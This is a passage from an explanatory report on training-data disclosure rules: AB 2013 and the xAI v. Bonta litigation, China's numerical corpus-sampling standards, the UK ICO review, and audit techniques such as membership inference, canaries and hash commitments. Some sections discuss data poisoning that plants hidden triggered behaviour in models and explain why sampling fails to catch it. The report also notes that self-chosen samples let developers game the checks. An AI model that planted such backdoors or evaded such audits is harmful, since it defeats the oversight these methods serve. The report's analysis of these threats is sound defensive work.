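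| Processing | "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy; steps to reduce personal information | tools that obscure sensitive data; post-training to keep personal information out of answers |
| Synthetic data | used, with no purpose given | used |

OpenAI's summary contains nothing about safety filtering. It lists only performance and accuracy as purposes for processing the data, although OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss describe a filter for hazardous biology. Because one summary covers every system, readers also can't tell whether OpenAI filtered the data for one model and not for another. The last sentence, which refers readers to the system cards, may be the most useful to a safety researcher.

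Anthropic's summary gives slightly more detail. Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that the summary lists "safety and adversarial data" as one of four types of training data. This suggests that Anthropic trained its models on examples of harmful requests or attacks, but it doesn't show which knowledge, if any, the company removed. Johnston found nothing specific about how Anthropic filters its data.

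Johnston also found that several answers were incomplete or misleading. Anthropic describes its datasets as containing "billions of tokens", while OpenAI gives "trillions" and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. For the dates of collection, Anthropic refers readers to its system cards, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7 did not give them. The summary mentions web pages and commercial suppliers, but not the books that Anthropic bought and scanned or the pirated ones it downloaded. A detection program classified the whole document as AI-written, but it matters more whether anyone at Anthropic checked the answers against the data, which outsiders can't tell. Johnston still thinks this may be the best of the summaries he compared.

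xAI put its summary in a document called its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. Popular AI reports that it lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, and Johnston considers it about as vague as OpenAI's. Google can't be compared on the same topics. In mid-January, Goodwin knew of no summaries except OpenAI's and Anthropic's, though xAI had already posted its own.

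Johnston criticises the law as well as the companies. He points out that it requires developers to disclose the date they first used a dataset, but does not explicitly require them to disclose anything about abuse images, information on biological weapons, or the specific steps taken to filter them out. He is right that dangerous material is not among the listed topics, but a developer that removed such material for safety would arguably have to state that as a purpose of its data cleaning. If the attorney general read the law that way, OpenAI's sentence on processing would look incomplete.

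### AB 412 and lists of copyrighted works

The summaries also do little to help an artist find out whether a company trained on a particular drawing, because AB 2013 does not expressly require developers to list individual works. In February 2025, Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan introduced *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) in the California Legislature, which proposed that developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data.

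Opponents object that nobody could comply. Copyright applies automatically to nearly everything people write, draw or photograph, and no register lists it all. Web pages often don't show who owns their contents, and Goodwin notes that even the licensing status of open-source data is hard to verify. People also couldn't check billions of documents one by one.

The objection is convincing against a duty to identify every protected work, but weaker against a duty to search the corpus for works that owners have registered or asked about, since software can look for matches. Either version of AB 412 would do little for safety, because safety researchers have little use for a list of titles.

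### xAI's three arguments

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and posted its limited summary the next day. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 while the case continued. It argued that the law takes its property without payment, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

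The property argument concerns trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner tries to keep secret. xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. In an example from its motion, many developers might train on federal and state court websites, but one that also thought of using Justia, a legal website, could gain an advantage. Rivals that learned of this source could then use it too.

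The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. xAI argues that publishing a secret destroys it, because the owner can no longer exclude others from it, and that California offers nothing in return. It adds that it began building its models in early 2023, before the bill existed, and could not have expected a law that reaches back to 2022. Sokhansanj thinks this last point could strengthen the claim.

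California replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to publish, according to Popular AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries without apparent difficulty, which supports California's position. xAI also told the court that its own summary reveals no trade secrets, so it has lost nothing if that summary is sufficient. Otherwise, its claim depends on what else California demands, and the state has not yet demanded anything specific.

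The less demanding California's lawyers make the law sound in court, the harder it may be for the attorney general to insist later on details such as what a safety filter removed.

xAI bases its speech argument on the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's choice not to speak, even when the government wants only facts. It argues that consumers judge an AI model by how well it works and can learn that from the documents developers publish about test results. Only competitors, in its view, have the expertise to use a list of data sources. xAI also argues that California is targeting certain viewpoints. As evidence, it cites the law's exemptions and a legislative analysis that describes training data as "riddled with implicit and explicit biases".

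California treats the summaries as factual product information that helps people compare systems and consider where a system's biases or limitations come from. The argument that they don't help consumers has some force for the present summaries, mainly because the answers are so general. A buyer could hardly use the table above to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. But a hospital choosing a model could use a more specific disclosure, such as a statement that the developer had removed much of the text on infectious diseases from the training data.

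xAI's third argument is that the law is unconstitutionally vague, because it defines neither "dataset" nor "data point" and doesn't specify whether a summary should have 100 words or 100 pages. "Dataset" could mean each collection taken from a website or the public internet as a whole. The list of topics is also open-ended, so a company that covered all twelve could still have left something out. This is a reasonable complaint about the law's drafting. Official guidance could settle much of it without a court striking down the law.

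### How strictly courts review disclosure laws

The speech argument depends on how much California has to prove. US courts use three main tests for laws that compel companies to disclose information, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | most laws that dictate what someone must say | the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | the law fails |
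| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | commercial speech | the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | varies |
| *Zauderer* review | factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | the law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | the law survives |

Commercial speech is speech closely tied to buying and selling, such as an advertisement or a product label. Courts would normally apply the most lenient test to a rule that a cereal box must list its ingredients. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, used that test to uphold a local rule requiring phone shops to warn customers about radiation guidelines.

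The boundaries have since become less certain. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring notices in crisis pregnancy centres, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation. The court did not consider those reports commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. xAI wants strict scrutiny applied to AB 2013 too.

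### Why the judge refused to block the law

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement of the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he let the case continue because California had not ruled out taking action against xAI. But to have the law suspended before a full trial, xAI had to show it was likely to win, and he found that it had not done so on any of its arguments.

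Bernal accepted that datasets might qualify as trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data, and it had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. On xAI's claim that the law was vague, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent trouble.

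The speech argument came closest to succeeding. Bernal reasoned that a law requiring a company to inform the public directly gets strict scrutiny unless it regulates commercial speech. He concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI products. He gave little weight to the phrase about biased data, which came from a labour organisation that supported the bill, not from the law or any legislator.

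He then chose intermediate scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold write that he seemed inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but thought the case too far from misleading advertising, the setting in which the lenient test arose. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) says that he applied the lenient test, but PPC Land, like Sokhansanj and Arnold, reports that he used the intermediate one. The judge rejected xAI's claim that no consumer could use the information. He found too little evidence so far to decide whether the law demands more than it needs to, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point.

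### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and organisations. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and asks the court to use the most lenient test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief that also favours relaxed review for laws requiring accurate information about products.

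The non-profit says in its brief that parents care whether their children's chatbots were trained on datasets known to contain abuse images. That is a good reason for a disclosure law, but the current summaries don't help those parents, because a company that had trained on the original LAION-5B could describe it as "publicly available data".

The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Popular AI notes that Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to temporarily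 suspend enforcement against xAI, so a ruling for California would not end the case.

### What the ruling could mean for safety laws

The court's reasoning could affect several laws that deal more directly with safety. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, and both laws also provide for reports of serious incidents. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten both laws and a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

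Sokhansanj and Arnold mention no duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act to describe training data. A developer that relied on a data filter to reduce a catastrophic risk might describe the filter in its safety framework. But a developer that had no filter, or relied on other safeguards, could probably leave out training data. If a court struck down AB 2013, these laws would therefore be a poor substitute for it.

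Laws that require safety frameworks might also be harder to defend in court than AB 2013, which mostly requires facts, such as whether a developer licensed its data. A safety framework contains judgements about which risks are serious and what would reduce them. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law on reports about risks to children online, partly because it required companies to give opinions on what was harmful. A court could object to requiring a company's account of catastrophic risk for the same reason.

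California could win this appeal on grounds that would do little to help defend safety laws. Its best argument so far is that training data summaries help people choose products such as chatbots. But a plan to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen mainly protects people who will never buy the model, so courts might find the plan too remote from buying and selling to count as commercial speech.

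Incident reports that go only to officials may be safer from legal challenge, because Bernal distinguished disclosing information directly to the public from reporting it to the government. The trade-secret argument is also weaker against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

Even a narrower ruling by the Ninth Circuit approving Bernal's use of intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for challenging each new law, and courts could suspend some laws for long periods while considering them. Whitmer and Rashkovich, who support California in the case, call xAI's speech argument a possible "roadmap" for such challenges. Rashkovich still told Transformer he expects the courts to lean towards California.

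Congress would face the same constitutional limits. Under a bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, the Federal Trade Commission would write the rules on what developers disclose about their training data. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. For safety filtering, legislators could meet that test by asking developers which subjects they removed from their data and roughly how much text that was. Asking whether the data was "safe" would be easier to challenge and would produce less informative answers.

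## China's numerical limits on training data

Chinese standards limit how much harmful text a training corpus may contain. A developer should not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 96% of a random sample from the whole corpus should be free of 31 listed risks. These risks include pornography, discrimination, breaches of privacy, and political speech that the Communist Party does not tolerate. California's AB 2013 and the EU's public summary requirement make developers describe their training data but set no such limits.

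### The measures and the standards

China's binding rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company can develop a model for research or internal use without following them.

Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". Article 7 requires developers to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, normally obtain consent for personal information, and take "effective measures" to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The final text requires only improvement, whereas an earlier draft required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots.

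The measures contain no numerical limits. The numbers come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, released a preliminary draft in October 2023 and the final version in February 2024. Two national standards followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year:

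- GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), covers the whole service, from training data to users' complaints.
- GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers the data in more detail.

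The "T" means that a standard is recommended, not mandatory. Companies still have a practical reason to follow these two, because officials use such standards when deciding whether a service can open to the public. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft both.

### Limits, samples and records

| Step | What the standards ask for |
|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source | check a random sample, and don't collect if over 5% is illegal or unhealthy |
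| After collecting | check again, and don't train on the source if over 5% is |
| Before training | filter all the data, using keywords, classifiers or manual checks |
| Manual check of the corpus | at least 4,000 random items, of which at least 96% must pass |
| Automated check of the corpus | at least 10% of all items, of which at least 98% must pass |
| Variety of sources | at least two for each language and type of data, each supplying at least 1% |
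| Foreign data | combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data |

GB/T 45654 applies the two corpus checks to each type of data, so a developer training on text and images would check 4,000 items of each. These numbers are in an appendix marked "for reference" in GB/T 45654, but in the main text of GB/T 45652.

A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. The 1% rule makes little sense for individual websites, because at most 100 sources can each supply 1% of the text and a web corpus draws on millions of sites. Developers presumably count a large web collection as a single source. But that weakens the 5% limit, because a site full of illegal material could be included in a collection that averages only 2% illegal material.

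GB/T 45652 also requires detailed records:

- for web data, the address of the item or its page
- for data from another organisation, the names of the dataset and the organisation, and the contract or licence
- for users' data, their authorisation, the name of the service and an identifier for each user
- for AI-generated data used in fine-tuning, the AI service, its version and the date
- for filtering, the dataset, the method, the result and what the developer did about it
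- for each batch of training data, a label that lets the developer trace its content

Records like these would help a developer trace planted documents, but the user identifiers reduce privacy because they link people to the text they typed.

### What counts as harmful

The 31 risks fall into five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
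| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copyright infringement, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, breaches of privacy, endangering someone's health |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | seriously inaccurate or unhelpful content, for example in medicine |

The first four groups define "illegal and unhealthy information" for the 5% limit. The first group includes political dissent as well as terrorism and pornography, so an essay supporting Taiwan's independence could count as a failure in the same way as a terrorist recruitment video. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the standard's procedures cover user safety but put the regime's political security first.

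One pass rate covers all the risks, so if a developer reports 97%, the reader can't tell whether the other 3% is pornography, copied novels or criticism of the government. Two developers could report the same rate after removing very different material.

The list of 31 risks also leaves out most of the dangerous technical knowledge that the *Deep Ignorance* filter was designed to remove. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to biological and chemical weapons, and to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, but it included no test for these dangers, and the list doesn't mention them. A terrorist's bomb-making manual might fail for promoting terrorism, but a published paper on how a virus spreads between mammals would probably pass.

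### How a service gets approved

The 2023 measures require a safety assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this includes ordinary chatbots and image generators.

Under TC260-003, a company can assess itself or hire an outside agency. It reports whether it meets each requirement and supplies evidence. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign the report. A company that misses the 96% pass rate can still apply, but it must show that another measure works as well or explain how it will meet the requirement later.

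The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the next steps:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.
2. It describes its training data and model, and submits the safety assessment, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra moderation and some without.
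3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it and tries again.
4. The national regulator reviews the documents and carries out its own technical review. If it approves, the company gets a filing number.

A company that only connects its app to a model that already has a filing goes through a lighter registration and doesn't submit a safety assessment.

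The guide's list of documents does not include the corpus. Officials test the model but normally rely on the company's report that 96% of its data sample passed. They could go further under Article 19 of the 2023 measures, which requires companies to explain their training data to inspectors and give them "necessary technical, data, and other supports". This gives Chinese officials a clearer power to examine data than the EU's AI Office has over general-purpose models.

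Scholars disagree about whether this is simple registration or a licence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers, found that it worked much like a licence. The regulator could test a model repeatedly and delay its release until satisfied. Some lawyers said that the regulator outsourced the tests, and everyone interviewed expected the tests to focus on the content of the model's answers. By August 2024, 190 models had completed the process. The government doesn't publish unsuccessful attempts, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* reports that seven on-device services, including Apple Intelligence, were added to the system in July 2026.

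### What a sample of 4,000 can measure

In a sample of 4,000, a 96% pass rate allows at most 160 failures. If exactly 160 items fail, the best estimate is that 4% of the corpus is harmful. The standard error of that estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times0.96}{4{,}000}}\approx0.0031,$$

or 0.31 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true share is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%. The size of the corpus hardly matters. A random sample of 4,000 is about as precise for a billion documents as for a million.

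The test therefore separates good corpora from bad ones quite sharply, at least if the reviewers make no mistakes:

| True share of harmful items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

A developer that draws its own samples can report only the best one, and the standards don't require it to report those it discarded. If 4.5% of a corpus is harmful, a developer that reports the best of ten samples has about an even chance of passing. An official could prevent this selective reporting by choosing the items.

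The standards don't define an "item", and the choice of definition can also affect whether a corpus passes. Suppose every document has ten paragraphs, and one document in five contains a single forbidden paragraph. The failure rate is 20% if the developer counts documents, but the corpus passes if the developer counts paragraphs, because only 2% of them fail.

The automated check covers at least 100 million items in a corpus of a billion, so it has almost no sampling error. Its weakness is that a worse classifier makes the test easier to pass. If 6% of the items are harmful and the classifier detects only a third of them, it flags 2% and the corpus passes. A developer may also use the same classifier to filter the corpus before testing it. Filtering removes nearly everything the classifier can detect, so a high score is almost guaranteed. The manual check is more meaningful, provided that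 the reviewers are independent and know what to look for.

### Why the samples miss rare items

Some harmful data is far too rare for a sample of 4,000. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden behaviour. If a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 planted ones, the chance that the manual sample includes at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{10^9}\right)^{4{,}000}\approx0.001,$$

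or about 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of including one, a developer would need to sample about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one person roughly 100 years of full-time work.

If none of the 4,000 sampled items fails, a developer can be 95% confident only that less than about 0.075% of the corpus is harmful. A corpus of one billion documents could still contain as many as 750,000 harmful ones.

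The automated sample would contain about 25 of the 250 planted documents, but the classifier would have to recognise them. A document that teaches a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase doesn't match any of the 31 risks. Even if the classifier flagged all 25, the pass rate would fall by only 0.000025 percentage points.

GB/T 45652 recommends a separate check for poisoned data, but a developer can skip it and still comply. GB/T 45654 requires regular checks of the model for backdoors but doesn't specify a method.

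### Effects on Chinese models

Chinese models censor political topics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more false statements. The differences shrank on less sensitive questions, so general differences in technology can't fully explain them. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't show that regulation caused the censorship.

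It's even harder to tell how much the limits on training data contribute. Woo (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. The researchers concluded that companies add much of it after training. Some material may also be missing from the training data because the government had already removed it from the Chinese web, not because AI developers filtered it out. Developers partly offset this by using foreign sites such as Wikipedia, which cover forbidden subjects like the Tiananmen Square massacre.

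Companies have a reason not to rely on filtering alone, because finished models are also tested. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. The second list includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, which a model would have trouble answering acceptably if the company had removed all politics from its corpus. Teaching the model the approved answers in post-training is probably easier. According to Woo, specialised agencies now help companies pass the tests.

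The rules may have some benefits for users. Woo reports that outside researchers found Chinese chatbots safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and a lower risk of steering people towards self-harm. But in English, Chinese chatbots were easier than American ones to trick into giving dangerous information. That weakness may come mainly from post-training, but the risk list doesn't address it, since developers can keep much of the dangerous knowledge in the corpus.

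It is also unclear how strictly officials enforce the newer rules. In its introduction to the English translation of GB/T 45654, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions whether the stricter ones are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

### Using the method for safety

China's approach has an advantage over the EU's and California's because developers have to measure what remains in their data after filtering, and someone else could repeat the measurement. They can't satisfy the standard by writing that they filtered the data "for quality and safety". The approach also applies before training, when developers can still easily change the corpus.

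Another government could adopt the method with a different list of risks, but a 4% limit would be useless for weapons knowledge. If one document in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 4,000 will contain about four, so the corpus will pass with a score of about 99.9% without any filtering.

Sampling would work better if officials drew from the documents most likely to be dangerous. Suppose an official draws 4,000 documents that a biology filter scored just below its cut-off, and experts judge 400 of them dangerous. The official would know that about 10% of that group is dangerous, give or take one percentage point, and could ask the developer to lower the cut-off. Reporting a separate result for each risk would also help, because it would show whether a developer had removed criticism of the government or instructions for making weapons.

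## Checking what a developer reports about its data

Officials need access to a corpus before they can sample it, but most regulators have to rely on what developers tell them. In October 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published the results of two years of questioning foundation model developers. It found that many of them don't sufficiently understand whether their training data contains personal information, according to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Even an honest developer may therefore tell regulators something about its data that it has never checked.

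### What the UK regulator learned by asking

The programme grew out of an earlier consultation. Stephen Almond, a senior official at the ICO, reported a "serious lack of transparency" about training data in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024). The following year the ICO picked 11 developers to supervise, based on their share of the UK market, how likely they were to break the law, and whether they used higher-risk datasets.

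TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) explains that the ICO worked from information supplied by the developers and from its own view of where the law was unclear. The ICO looked at whether developers had a lawful reason to use personal data, what they told the public, and how they treated people who asked to see their data or objected to its use. TLT's account mentions no inspection of the datasets, though UK law allows the ICO to order a company to hand over information or submit to an audit.

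Much of the ICO's criticism was of vague wording, such as a statement that training data "may incidentally include personal data", which nobody could prove false. In its statement under California's training data law, which Shen and colleagues quote, Google similarly says that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material.

The ICO is stricter about special category data, which includes information on people's health, religion and sexuality. It presumes that developers are processing such data, whether or not they mean to, unless they can show that their datasets contain none. Where no legal exception applies, it recommends that they avoid collecting the data or filter it out. It also expects evidence that their safeguards work. A safety regulator could similarly presume that any large web corpus contains dangerous technical knowledge until the developer shows otherwise, and ask how well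 the developer's filter performed.

Ten developers made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Most of the changes described in the published accounts are to documents. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at each stage of development. Apple's promise is the most relevant to safety. The company will add details of its "safety measures and exclusion filters" to its privacy documents, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*.

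The ICO is monitoring these promises, but it announced no penalties for the ten developers. It also concedes that current training practices are technically hard to reconcile with UK data protection law, and it has raised the problem with the government. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* suggests a sceptic might ask what happens when a very large company ignores the law.

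The eleventh developer was X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The ICO suspended its supervision of the company when it opened a formal investigation, which is ongoing. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that the ICO is also investigating X Internet Unlimited Company, a related business. Both investigations concern the use of personal data in connection with Grok and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos.

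As Hunton explains, the ICO also considers that a model may itself contain personal data if someone could extract a person's details from it or use it to single that person out. This position gives outsiders a way to test some claims. If a developer reports that it removed passwords and email addresses, a researcher can try to make the model produce them. Any that appear would show that the removal was incomplete, but a failed attempt would prove little, since a model can memorise something without ever repeating it.

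### Matching the disclosure to the claim

Shen and colleagues divide disclosure into descriptions and access. Descriptions can cover the dataset, including its size, sources and processing, or the supply chain behind it, including licences, vendors, and the pay of the people who labelled the data. Access ranges from looking up single documents to seeing the whole corpus. They then worked out the least disclosure that would serve each of 14 aims, and whether anyone could verify it. These are five of them:

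| What someone wants to establish | Least disclosure needed | How anyone could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data contains personal information | description of contents and collection | a regulator examines the data or waits for complaints |
| Whether it includes one's own name and likeness | lookup | a user can try to extract them, but failure proves nothing |
| Whether it represents the population | large random sample or the whole corpus | an auditor examines what the developer provides |
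| Whether the developer kept test questions out | description of processing | the model's behaviour may reveal large omissions |
| Whether the developer's data workers had fair pay | description of the supply chain | consumers can't |

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in current policy. A specification gap exists when the required disclosure can't serve its stated aim, as when an author who wants to know about one book gets a general description of a dataset. An enforcement gap exists when nobody makes companies comply or checks what they write. An impact gap exists when accurate disclosures change nothing, perhaps because readers can't use them or every competing product has the same fault. US home buyers, for instance, can face 50 different disclosure forms, but these haven't stopped predatory lending.

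Their evidence on enforcement comes mainly from US food labels. The Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels between 1998 and 2008, although the market contained hundreds of thousands of claims. Federal law lets competitors, but not consumers, sue over labels. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that POM Wonderful could sue Coca-Cola over a drink's pomegranate content, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola. The government had meanwhile investigated POM's own health claims.

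Competitors are an even weaker check on training data. A juice company can have a laboratory test a rival's product, but a finished model doesn't contain its corpus in a form that anyone can read. Honest disclosure can also be expensive, because a developer that admits to using certain books may face a copyright claim far larger than the fine for not disclosing them. Under California's law, that fine is at most $2,500 per violation.

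Food labels also show that companies can comply with a reporting rule without helping consumers. After the US required labels to declare sesame, companies reported it as an ingredient more often, because listing it was less risky than leaving it out. A developer could protect itself in the same way by reporting that its data may contain every kind of sensitive material. Labeling rules may still work, and Shen and colleagues cite signs of stricter enforcement in Mexico.

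### Confirming that a developer applied a filter

None of the 14 aims is to confirm that a developer applied a safety filter. The closest aim is to confirm that the developer processed data to improve quality, and Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators check this by inspecting the source code.

Suppose a developer reports that it removed documents on hazardous biology from its whole corpus. An official who read the code could confirm that a filter exists, but not that the developer ran it on everything. Apertus's toxicity filter, for example, skipped several large datasets. With full access to the finished corpus, the official could check how much dangerous text remains, which matters most for what the model can learn. But the official couldn't tell from the finished corpus alone whether the filter removed a missing document or the developer never collected it.

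All the levels that Shen and colleagues describe concern data the developer used for training. To check a filter, an official also needs access to what the developer threw out:

| Part of the claim | What an official would need |
|---|---|
| The filter exists | the word list, or the trained classifier and its cut-off |
| It ran on every dataset | samples of each dataset from before and after filtering |
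| It caught most dangerous documents | expert review of documents that it kept |
| It removed little else | expert review of documents that it dropped |
| It reduced the model's knowledge | tests of the model and, ideally, of a second one trained without the filter |

If the developer started from Common Crawl, an official could check part of the developer's report with lookups alone. Common Crawl is public, so the official could list hazardous papers in it and look up which of them are in the finished corpus. If the developer claims that its filter catches 95% of such papers, about one in 20 should remain. A developer that knew the list in advance could delete those papers, so the official would have to keep the list secret until the developer had finalized the corpus.

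### Looking for traces in the model

A model usually predicts text from its corpus slightly better than similar text that it hasn't seen. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a document was in the corpus. In a simple version, the tester measures the model's average penalty per token on the document, $L(x)$, and on comparable documents that can't have been in the corpus, $\bar L$. The larger the difference

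$$\bar L-L(x),$$

the more likely it is that the model trained on document $x$.

The difference can be large for other reasons. A legal notice full of stock phrases is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. Testers often use documents written after the model was trained for comparison, but these also contain new names and events that make them harder to predict. The difference can also be small for a document the model did train on, because a large model may see it only once among trillions of tokens. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the methods barely beat random guessing in most settings.

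Faint traces can still add up over a large collection. Suppose a test flags 52% of documents that were in a corpus and 50% of documents that weren't. That is useless for one document. Over 10,000 independent documents, the test would flag about 5,200 if the developer had used them and 5,000 if it hadn't. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.5\times0.5}=50,$$

so a difference of 200 would be convincing. The calculation assumes a perfectly matched comparison set, which is hard to find in practice.

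A more basic difficulty, according to Shen and colleagues, is that people don't agree on what it means for a document to be "in" a corpus. In one copyright case, a US court let data owners inspect OpenAI's training data. An inspector who searched such data for exact sequences of words could miss a paraphrase or a translation. Models can also reproduce passages that weren't in their corpus, so a developer could delete every exact match and still leave enough fragments for the model to reconstruct the text.

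Membership inference is particularly unsuitable for confirming that a safety filter kept certain documents out of the training data, because a weak test will often find nothing whether or not they were there. An official would learn more by testing the base model, before any training to refuse, with questions like those in *Deep Ignorance*. If the model scores at chance, it probably lacks the knowledge the filter was meant to remove, though the score doesn't show why.

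### Planting evidence in the data

A canary is a unique piece of text, such as a random code, that someone plants in data so that they can later detect whether a model was trained on it. To test for one, an auditor generates 999 other random codes of the same kind and compares how well the model predicts each of the 1,000. If the model never trained on the canary, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it predicts the canary best. Membership inference on ordinary documents doesn't have such a reliable error rate, because nobody chose those documents at random.

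A canary has to appear in the training data often enough for the model to learn it. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, looked for random-looking codes that happened to be in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They could detect a code reliably if it appeared at least 90 times. But some training methods, such as the Goldfish loss used for Apertus, make memorisation less likely even when a passage appears more than 100 times. Canaries might still work on Apertus, because comparing probabilities is a more sensitive test than checking whether the model repeats a passage. Even so, a technique that protects privacy probably also makes canaries harder to detect.

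An auditor could test a filter with canaries, which are codes hidden in the data before the developer filters it. One set would go in ordinary documents and another in documents on the filter's target subject. If the filter works, the trained model should recognise only the codes from the ordinary documents. The auditor would have to spread each code over many different documents, because deduplication might remove copies of the same one. The developer must also be unable to spot the codes, or it could delete the second set by hand.

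A data watermark is a statistical pattern, invisible to readers, that runs through many documents and persists in the outputs of a model trained on them. Companies whose terms forbid rivals to train on their models' outputs could use watermarks to detect violations. Watermarks could also test what a developer reports in the EU template about which AI models generated its synthetic data. Shen and colleagues caution that both canaries and watermarks have to survive attempts to remove them, and cleaning the text or having another AI model rewrite it might remove them by accident.

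### Committing to a corpus before training

A developer can give a regulator a fingerprint of its corpus before training starts and use it later to prove what the corpus contained. To make the fingerprint, the developer combines the cryptographic hashes of all its documents into a single hash, called the root. The LAION investigation also used cryptographic hashes, to recognise known images.

Real hashes are long, so this example uses two-digit fingerprints for a corpus of four documents. The combined fingerprint of $a$ and $b$ is the last two digits of $3a+7b$.

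1. The developer computes a fingerprint for each document and puts them in order: 12, 30, 47, 81.
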